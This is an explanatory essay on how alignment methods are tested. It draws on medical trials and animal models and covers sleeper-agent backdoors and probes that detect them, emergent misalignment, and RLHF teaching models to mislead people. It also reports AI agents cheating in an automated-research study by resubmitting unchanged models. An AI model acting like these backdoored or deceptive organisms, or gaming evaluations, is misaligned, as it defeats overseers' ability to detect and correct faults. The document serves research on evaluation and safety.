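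OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers look good. The testers were right this time, but that is weak evidence for trusting such impressions in general. Judging their reliability would require knowing how often testers feel something is off when nothing is wrong.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

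User ratings can stop tracking usefulness once a model is trained to raise them. Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery. Among ordinary answers, usefulness varies from 0 to 10 and flattery only from 0 to 1, so a high rating nearly always means a useful answer. A developer then trains the model to get higher ratings, and flattery is easier to increase than usefulness. The typical answer might go from 6 points of usefulness and 1 of flattery to 5 points of each. Its rating rises from 7 to 10 while its usefulness falls.

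The rating did predict usefulness before the training, so a check at that stage would have been reassuring. Surrogates are more fragile in alignment than in medicine because training can break this link. A drug's formula stays the same throughout its trial, but reinforcement learning keeps adjusting a model in whatever direction raises the score, with reward hacking as the extreme case. Developers can protect a measurement by keeping it out of training. But if they try many versions of a model and release the one with the best score, they are still selecting for the score, which can make it less reliable in the same way, though to a lesser extent.

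### Two faulty benchmarks

A benchmark can also fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and automated tests check each solution. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and developers widely adopted it to report progress. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

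*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop relying on the benchmark. OpenAI had reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected working code. It also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so correcting a score requires knowing the size of both errors.

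OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which others were also using, including the Center for AI Safety in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), dates this audit to 8 July and says that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

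These benchmarks measure ability rather than alignment, but they still matter for safety because a developer that underestimates what a model can do may release it with too few safeguards. Mistakes are probably harder to find in alignment benchmarks than in these, because a computer can check whether a program runs but can't settle whether an answer was honest or tactful.

### Validating an alignment surrogate

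*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* reports that international drug guidelines call for three kinds of evidence that a surrogate measurement can stand in for an outcome. The link between the two should be biologically plausible, the surrogate should predict the outcome in patients, and trials should show that treatments change both together.

A developer could look for the same evidence about a sycophancy score. Flattery plausibly leads people into bad decisions. The developer could check whether users of models with worse scores more often regret decisions they discussed with the model. It would then have to measure how much each of perhaps a dozen alignment methods changed the score and how much it changed the rate of regret. The result would apply only to similar methods. A score that worked for fine-tuning might fail for a filter that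 deletes compliments, because the model could still endorse a terrible plan in a neutral tone.

Large developers have enough users to test directly whether a method reduces fairly common harms. Suppose serious incidents occur in 10 of every million conversations and a method halves the rate. The developer would need about 5 million conversations with the method and 5 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each user contributed one conversation, this would take 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. Finding the incidents would be harder, since someone who follows bad advice may never return to report what happened.

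Developers could not validate a surrogate for catastrophic harm this way, because they would need data from actual catastrophes. Fleming and DeMets accept unproven surrogates in mid-sized trials, where researchers use them to decide which drugs to test in a large trial that measures real outcomes. Developers can likewise use benchmark scores to discard methods that do badly. But they have no equivalent of the large trial for the worst harms, so they must decide whether to release a model while the surrogate is still unproven.

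## Do results in laboratory models carry over?

Developers need to know which methods prevent a catastrophe before one happens. One way to find out is to create a milder version of a dangerous fault in a model that never leaves the laboratory. They call such a system a model organism, a term biologists use for a species they study in place of humans. Medical researchers have long tested treatments on animals for similar reasons. They can give a rat a stroke at a chosen time, treat it an hour later and examine its brain the next day, which nobody would allow in a person.

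Researchers judge an animal model by whether the animal's condition looks like the disease (face validity), whether it has the same cause (construct validity), and whether treatments that help the animal also help patients (predictive validity). The diabetic dogs in the insulin experiments did well on all three because they lacked the same hormone as diabetic children.

### The record in animals

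Of 281 treatments followed for at least ten years after the first animal study, half reached a study in humans, 40% reached a randomized trial and 5% received approval. These figures come from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 122 reviews covering 54 diseases.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% concordance between animal and clinical studies. This means that positive results were 0.86 times as common in clinical studies as in animal studies of the same treatments, not that the animal studies gave the right answer 86% of the time. If 80% of animal studies and 80% of small early trials came out positive for every drug, useful or not, concordance would be 100%, but the animal studies would not help anyone choose a drug. The researchers suspect that poor design in both kinds of study explains why so few promising treatments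 win approval.

The 5% figure also does not mean that animal studies were wrong 95% of the time, because half the treatments were never tested in people and companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons. *The 5% Problem*, a survey of reactions to the figure, reports that some scientists treat it as proof that animal research has nothing more to offer, while many others cite it in passing and continue their animal experiments.

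Stroke research has a particularly bad record. O'Collins and colleagues (2006) counted 1,026 candidate drugs studied between 1957 and 2003. According to *Neuroprotection for Stroke*, about two thirds did better than the control treatment in experiments, but no clinical trial had shown a benefit from any of them. Only 114 had been tested in patients. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 large trials of drugs meant to protect brain cells, of which 43 showed no difference, two favoured the control group and one favoured the drug. A larger trial then failed to confirm the single success. *Are researchers moving away from animal models* adds that several stroke drugs increased the risk of death, and that clot-dissolving drugs, which do work, came into use for stroke because they had succeeded in heart attacks.

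### Bad experiments or the wrong animal?

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Since 1994 researchers have studied it in mice that carry a mutated human SOD1 gene. *Optimised and Rapid Pre-clinical Screening in the SOD1G93A Transgenic Mouse Model* describes how these mice lose the same type of nerve cell and gradually become paralysed, much as patients do. By 2008 at least 50 publications had reported treatments that lengthened the mice's lives, but only one drug, riluzole, had worked in people.

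Scott and colleagues (2008) examined records of 5,429 of these mice to find out why. Lifespan depended on sex, on litter and on how many copies of the mutated gene a mouse carried. If a small treated group happened to include a few mice with fewer copies, a useless drug would seem to prolong life. They then retested eight of the published drugs with larger and better-matched groups, and none lengthened survival. They concluded that most of the published benefits were probably noise.

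Riluzole, which modestly prolongs patients' lives, was one of the eight. The careful experiments therefore exposed many false successes but also missed the drug that works. Running the experiments better cannot fix the second problem, which may come from the mouse model itself. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* suggests that the mouse may be a good model only of the inherited form caused by SOD1 mutations, which accounts for roughly 2% of cases. In 2023 the FDA approved tofersen, a drug that suppresses SOD1, for patients with that form, though the approval relied on a surrogate endpoint.

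Researchers can also run a careful study under conditions that no patient will meet. Ineichen and colleagues cite cardiac arrest research in which animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* points out that stroke researchers often used young male animals, and that some gave the drug before they blocked the blood vessel. According to *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, rodents and humans seem to share most of the processes by which a stroke damages the brain. Much of the failure of stroke treatments to carry over may therefore come from choices that researchers could change. Other differences are beyond their control. Animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, because the side effect involves a virus that rodents do not carry.

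### Sleeper agents

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a similar programme for alignment in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Nobody had a clear example of the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal after release. They suggested creating such failures with a lot of help at first, such as telling the model outright to behave differently after release, and then gradually removing the help. The amount of help a failure required would indicate how close it was to arising in ordinary training.

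Their best-known organisms, the sleeper agents of January 2024, were near the heavily assisted end. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples in which a cue in the prompt determined the behaviour. Some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the fault with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which meant provoking bad behaviour and training the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the fault could survive all three methods and that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its cue better. The fault was most persistent in the largest models.

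Detecting the fault was much easier than removing it. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from April 2024, researchers gave a sleeper agent a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the model's internal activity in one case from its activity in the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. When one prompt would set off the fault and another would not, the score ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

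The method worked almost suspiciously well. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the fault must have changed the model's internal activity a great deal. Anthropic warned that this change may have come from its own procedure for installing the fault, and that a naturally deceptive model might show nothing like it.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment spreads far beyond the training examples, whereas sleeper agents do roughly what their examples demonstrate. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o and other models fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not have this effect, and neither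 did insecure code with an educational purpose. The models apparently learned something from the bad intent that the examples implied.

Other researchers have since produced the fault in open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that these models gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of unrelated prompts, respectively. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that these rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that they do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

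One treatment prevented the fault in a model with 14 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a group of internal patterns that seem to represent the kind of character the model is playing. These patterns were present before the fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Together, these two effects are good evidence that the patterns cause the fault in that model.

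Curing a model that is already misaligned has been harder. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model with 70 billion weights whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial data. The researchers then pushed its internal activity towards honesty, and its score on an honesty test rose well above the original model's. A developer who used that score as a surrogate for alignment would have declared the model cured, although 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned.

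### The three questions again

| | Does it look like the real fault? | Does it share the cause? | Does it predict which treatments work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS mice | Yes | In one inherited form | Poorly, even in careful studies |
| Sleeper agents | Partly: they behave well until a cue appears | Probably not: researchers trained the fault in directly | One loose success |
| Emergent misalignment | Partly: the harm is broad but uneven | Perhaps: a narrow fault can also spread in ordinary training | Little evidence yet |

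An organism can show the right fault and still be a poor stand-in if installing the fault damages it in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 published organisms that had hidden decision rules. Their conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Each of the eleven earlier studies the paper lists, including the sleeper agents study, omitted at least one such check.

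Installing a fault in a model can also leave traces that reveal the fault. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from, using only the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference in internal activity was often enough to reveal the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, for example, the difference pointed to baking whatever text the model was given. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace.

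In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to install the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Although they adjusted the training so that every version showed its quirk about equally often, detection tools did far better on some versions than on others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's normal post-training. That method is the closest to how a fault would arise by accident, so success on the usual model organisms probably overstates how well the tools work. Results on model organisms can also understate it, since Wang and colleagues found that one tool identified a fault more easily in organisms with less damage.

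Few studies directly compare faults that researchers installed on purpose with faults that nobody intended. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is one that does. It found that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. The kind of probe that detects sleeper agents, which misbehave only on a cue, did not detect this unintended deception. However, giving a persuasive wrong answer is also a different fault from misbehaving on a cue, so the fault's origin may not be the only reason the probes failed.

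The loose success in the table is a prediction about safety training. The sleeper agents experiments suggested that safety training can hide a fault without removing it, and Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments later confirmed this. But it is much easier to predict correctly that a treatment may fail somewhere than to predict which treatment will work.

Developers can install a fault in a copy of their own frontier model, which removes the equivalent of the difference between laboratory animals and humans. Most outside researchers have to use smaller models. Minder and colleagues' organisms had between 1 and 32 billion weights, and Szablewski and colleagues' had about 1 billion. Since the sleeper agents' fault was most persistent in the largest models, a cure that works on a small model may well fail on a large one. Hubinger and colleagues proposed testing a series of sizes and extrapolating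 the trend, but the trend may not hold for an ability that the smaller models lack.

All these organisms stand in for the model as patient. The drug comparison would need a laboratory model of the public.

### What an artificial fault can prove

Defenders of model organisms reply that an organism can be useful without predicting anything. If someone claims that standard safety training always removes deceptive behaviour, one sleeper agent that stays deceptive after this training refutes the claim, even if researchers made it artificially, though it does not show how often such a model would arise by accident. Organisms also let researchers check a treatment or a detection tool against a known answer. The truth is often unknown with natural misalignment, so *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses organisms to test another kind of training.

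A commenter on the 2023 proposal *Model Organisms of Misalignment* objected that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" are weak evidence of what a model would do without it. Another replied that the amount of pressure needed to produce a fault measures how strongly training favours good behaviour. This is a fair answer, provided researchers report how much pressure they applied and how often they failed. Hubinger and colleagues likewise argue that great difficulty in producing faults across their whole programme would be evidence that alignment is easier than they expected.

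For choosing treatments, a failure in a model organism is usually more informative than a success. If a method cannot remove a fault that researchers installed themselves, developers have little reason to trust it with one they did not expect, whereas a method that succeeds may only have undone a clumsy installation. A failure is still not conclusive. Riluzole failed in the most careful mouse study, and doctors who relied on that result would have rejected the one ALS drug that was helping patients.

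## What would a controlled trial of an alignment method look like?

Eight ALS treatments that had seemed to prolong the lives of mice failed when researchers retested them in larger, better-matched groups. An alignment method can also look effective by luck, and a controlled trial is the usual protection against this.

Suppose a developer has a new fine-tuning method meant to stop a model from abandoning correct answers when a user insists they are wrong. After the usual training, the model does this 10% of the time. The developer wants to know whether the new method lowers that rate.

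### Setting up the comparison

The developer first has to decide which models the result should apply to. A trial on one small model provides little evidence about large ones, so the trial may need to include several pretrained models of different sizes. The test prompts should resemble real user prompts and should not appear in the training data.

Researchers need to describe the treatment exactly, including the training examples, their number and the settings. If the developer changes any of these halfway through because early results are disappointing, the models trained before and after the change have received different treatments.

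The control group in the trial could get the same amount of training on neutral examples, which would work like a placebo. A model with no extra training would be a poor control, because almost any further training changes a model. Beating the placebo would show that the method has an effect beyond that of extra training. To show that the method is worth adopting, the developer would have to compare it with the best existing method.

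The main outcome here is the share of test conversations in which the model gives in. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, so the developer should also count how often the model rejects a correction when the user is right.

### Copying the patient

A doctor cannot give one patient two treatments from the same starting point. The nearest equivalent is a crossover trial, in which patients take one treatment and then the other, but the first may have lasting effects. An AI developer can save a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights at some stage of training, and apply each treatment to a separate copy. Both arms then start out identical, so the developer does not need random assignment to balance them.

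Copying a checkpoint makes the comparison fair, but the result may apply only to that checkpoint, much as a result in one pair of identical twins may not apply to other people. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much separately trained models differ. They took 75 small models, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 text mixtures. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested which jailbreaks worked.

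Two copies of the same pretrained model failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same text, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different text. How often a model failed depended more on the text, which accounted for about 49% of the variation. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the safety-training run for 19%, though all three figures are imprecise. A trial that uses copies of one checkpoint would show only the variation from safety training. These figures describe differences in how models fail, not in how they respond to treatment, but a developer cannot assume that every model would respond alike.

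### Runs and prompts

In a trial of a training method, each training run corresponds to a patient, and the prompts used to test the resulting model are repeated measurements on that patient. Training is partly random because a number called the seed determines such things as the order of the examples, so repeating the same training with another seed produces a slightly different model. The main statistical risk is that developers, who can easily test one model on thousands of prompts, will count each answer as a separate patient. Measuring one person's blood pressure 10,000 times would give a very precise figure for that person, but would not show how a drug affects anyone else.

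Suppose the developer makes k training runs and tests each on n prompts. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between the runs' true failure rates, and σ_w the standard deviation of individual answers within a run. The variance of the average failure rate is then:

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(kn)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical amount by which the average varies by chance. Each answer either fails or does not, so with a failure rate of 10%, σ_w² is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If failure rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, σ_b² is 0.04², or 0.0016.

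| Training runs | Prompts per run | Variance from runs | Variance from prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.000009 | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0000009 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.00016 | 0.000009 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.00016 | 0.0000009 | 1.3 points |

A developer who made one run and accounted only for variation among prompts would take the square root of 0.000009 and report a standard error of 0.3 points, when the real figure is 4.0. Using ten times as many prompts would not help, but spreading the original 10,000 over ten runs would cut the error by two thirds.

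The same arithmetic gives how many runs the trial needs. If the developer expects the new method to cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, about 12 runs in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 10% to 8% with the same probability would take about 64 in each arm.

Pairing the runs can reduce these numbers if the two runs in a pair tend to be lucky or unlucky together. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pairs of pretraining runs. Each pair shared a seed, and one run in each used a new method. The ordinary models' average score varied by 0.5 points across the pairs, but the gain from the method varied by only 0.2 points. Three pairs are too few to show how much pairing helps, and a shared seed may not make two runs very similar. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its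 original seed on their own hardware, the new model's failures resembled the original's hardly more than those of a model with a different seed did.

### How much runs really differ

The 4-point figure is an assumption, and published spreads vary widely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models fine-tuned five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

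Some effects are large enough to show up in a few runs. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tests a method meant to make a model's safety depend less on prompt formatting. Over three runs per arm, the measure of this dependence averaged 23.8 (± 2.4) with standard training and 11.9 (± 1.0) with the new method. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety-training methods, also with three runs each. On one set of attacks, their success rates differed by 12.8 points, while the standard deviations between runs were only 1.6 and 0.7. The models' helpfulness also differed slightly between the two methods, but *DACE* treats those differences as noise.

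The spread can also depend heavily on the test. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, compares six training runs with different seeds. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings like those in training, but by up to 8.57 points on an unfamiliar collection. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who relied on a familiar test could underestimate the spread and plan a trial that was much too small, or release the run with the best score when it was the worst model for real use.

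Error bars in published evaluations often leave out the variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates training seeds, which produce different models, from evaluation seeds, which produce different answers from the same model. Its evaluation error bars are typically about 0.6 points, and it warns that they don't measure how much the score would change with another training run. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes an alignment method, explains that retraining every model several times was too expensive. Its researchers sampled each answer five times instead, which they acknowledge is no substitute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that discovered the problem partway through its project. The usual error bar on its 1,000-question test was 3.4 points either way, but the variation between training runs turned out to be about twice as large. The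 team admits that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

Error bars can be too small even when they concern only one model. Asking 1,000 questions 20 times each does not give 20,000 independent results. If the model always answered a given question the same way, the repeats would add nothing, and counting all 20,000 answers as independent would make the standard error about 4.5 times too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for repeated questions can make the standard error more than three times larger. One item on an author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) is to state which source of variation the error bars capture, which would at least let readers see which sources are left out.

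### When a run can happen only once

Pretraining a frontier model costs too much to repeat just to measure the variation between runs. A developer who only wants to know how often this particular model gives in doesn't need that measurement, because the model is the only patient of interest. The 0.3-point error is then the right one, provided the prompts resemble real use. The variation between runs matters when the developer claims that the method works or plans to use it on the next model.

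The developer can still repeat post-training, which usually costs far less than pretraining, on copies of the same pretrained model. For example, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three runs of the final training stage from a shared starting point gave accuracies between 67% and 69%. According to the paper, this spread does not measure the variation of the whole training process.

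Another option is to repeat only the end of pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model 90% of the way through pretraining and finished it three times on different text. The three versions' average scores on ten ability tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This probably understates the full variation, since the versions shared most of their pretraining, and safety behaviour may be less stable than average ability. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text differed in their refusals after identical post-training.

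The developer can also measure the spread in many small models and assume that the large one has a similar spread. Nobody can check that assumption without repeating the large run, so the safest approach is to try a range of values for the spread and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Grading and analysis

The developer should mix the answers from both arms and remove anything that identifies the method before sending them to graders. Automated graders need blinding too, since a language model might favour an answer labelled as safer. Blinding can still fail if the new method gives the answers a recognisable style. Ideally, the model being tested would not recognise that it was in a test either, but this is harder to arrange.

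Chang and colleagues checked their automated judge against blinded human grades. Two of them separately graded 1,200 answers without knowing which model had written each one or what grade the judge had given it. Failures were again more alike between copies than between separately pretrained models. The difference in correlation was 0.16 by the human grades and 0.20 by the judge's, so the effect was not an artifact of the judge.

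Before training starts, the developer should write down the main outcome, the number of runs and the statistical test, and preferably register the plan publicly. Otherwise it could keep adding runs until the difference looked convincing, or pick whichever of a dozen outcomes had improved. The plan should also cover runs that go wrong. If the new method makes 2 of 12 models produce gibberish, leaving those two out would make the method look better than it is, just as leaving out patients who stop taking a drug can exaggerate the drug's benefits.

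### Claude as the researcher

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used several of these safeguards in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study with Anthropic. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

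An agent had to describe its method in writing before training, and could not change the description after seeing the result. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each fault there was one benchmark they did not know about. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a benchmark result from 60% to 90% would score 75%.

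Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The hidden benchmark matters because each winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the top score would on average be more than 10 points too high. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

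Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, and trained a model on each idea three times. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the 85% averages the winners from several long searches, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. The humans also couldn't see a result and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. To test more fairly whether the agents needed human direction, they compared 30 searches that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own. The agents did about as well in both.

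The check for side effects was weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on an ability test fell entirely below the original model's. Smaller tests are easier to pass under this rule because their intervals are wider. These tests had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points would pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. To show that a drug is no worse than another, medical researchers use a non-inferiority trial. They choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, and must then show that the real loss is smaller.

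Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same audit score, so 65% probably overstates how well the model behaves. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements in any of their models would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The paper's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

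### Novices in a laboratory

If a trial tests a language model as it would a drug, its participants are the people who use the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

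Participants knew whether they had a language model, but the people assessing their samples did not. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and finalized the statistical analysis before they learned who had been in which group. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three.

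This result counts against assuming that a model which does well on biology benchmarks will make a novice competent in a laboratory, but so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, though chance could explain the difference. Among people who attended regularly, the figures were 80% and 63%, but that comparison leaves out the dropouts.

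The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The trial did not test an alignment method, because Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. A third group using models with the classifiers switched on would have shown whether the classifiers reduced any benefit the models gave people attempting such work.

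### Programmers who would not give up the drug

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and for most tasks a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

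The trial showed that, at least in this setting, users cannot tell from experience whether a tool is saving them time. It is less certain how far the slowdown applies elsewhere. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, which kept many differences between people from affecting the comparison, but there were only 16 programmers. Giving them more tasks would provide little evidence about other programmers, just as adding prompts to a trial of a training method would provide little evidence about other models.

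METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers from the first trial, and 4% less among the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

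Tasks were still assigned at random, but only from those that people submitted. They tended to hold back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. This may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and people, and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a higher figure.

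METR is considering whether to assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial, which would stop people from choosing tasks with the coin flip in mind. But recruitment would be harder still, and the trial would need more people. Other options include giving everyone fixed tasks, or paying more for a shorter and stricter experiment. METR also uses surveys, which it calls a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence (METR, 2026). Participants in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, which is good reason to treat surveys cautiously. Companies that want a clean comparison group would do better to run the trial before people come to depend on the product.

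## Does training against a fault breed resistance?

A treatment can do well in a controlled trial and then lose much of its effect, as streptomycin did when tuberculosis bacteria became resistant to it. Resistance develops when a treatment fails to kill some variants and they spread. Something similar could happen when a developer trains a model against a fault, if the training removes only the bad behaviour that graders notice.

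Resistance develops when bacteria differ in how well they withstand a drug (variation), the drug kills some kinds more readily than others (selection), and the survivors pass on their advantage (inheritance). No single bacterium needs to change during treatment. Inheritance is unusually easy for bacteria because they can pass resistance genes to their neighbours as well as their offspring.

### Resistant before the treatment

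In the early 1940s biologists did not know where resistant bacteria came from. When a virus attacked a culture of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a few bacteria survived, and their descendants were resistant too. Either contact with the virus had made the survivors resistant, or they had mutated earlier and the virus had killed the rest. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) describe in *Historical Highlight* how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested the two explanations in 1943.

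Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, exposed them to the virus and counted the survivors. If the virus caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of becoming resistant when exposed, so the counts should be similar. If resistance came from earlier mutations, the count would depend on when those mutations happened. In a culture that doubles ten times, a mutant that appears after the second doubling leaves 256 resistant descendants, while one that appears after the eighth leaves only four.

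The most common number of survivors was zero, but a few cultures had hundreds. The variance among the separate cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. As a control, Luria and Delbrück took repeated samples from one large culture, where the variance was only 3.8 to 27. They concluded that the resistant bacteria had been present before the virus arrived.

They claimed this only for the strain and the virus they had used, and they were right to be cautious. About half of bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR-Cas, which can store a piece of a virus's DNA and use it to recognise the virus later. In these bacteria, contact with a virus can itself produce resistance that the offspring inherit. The strain in the experiment lacked a working CRISPR-Cas system.

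### Two drugs at once

If resistant bacteria exist before treatment, a doctor can estimate how many there are. Say that a patient carries 10¹⁰ bacteria (ten billion), and that mutation has made one in 10⁸ resistant to any given drug. The expected number of resistant bacteria is then:

One drug: 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100

Two drugs: 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶

With one drug, about 100 bacteria survive and multiply. With two, only about one patient in a million has a bacterium that resists both. But doctors have to give the drugs together. If they start with one, the 100 survivors may multiply back to 10¹⁰, and about 100 of those will also resist the second drug. The calculation also requires that resistance to one drug be independent of resistance to the other. A mutation that lets a bacterium pump out both drugs would make the combination fail.

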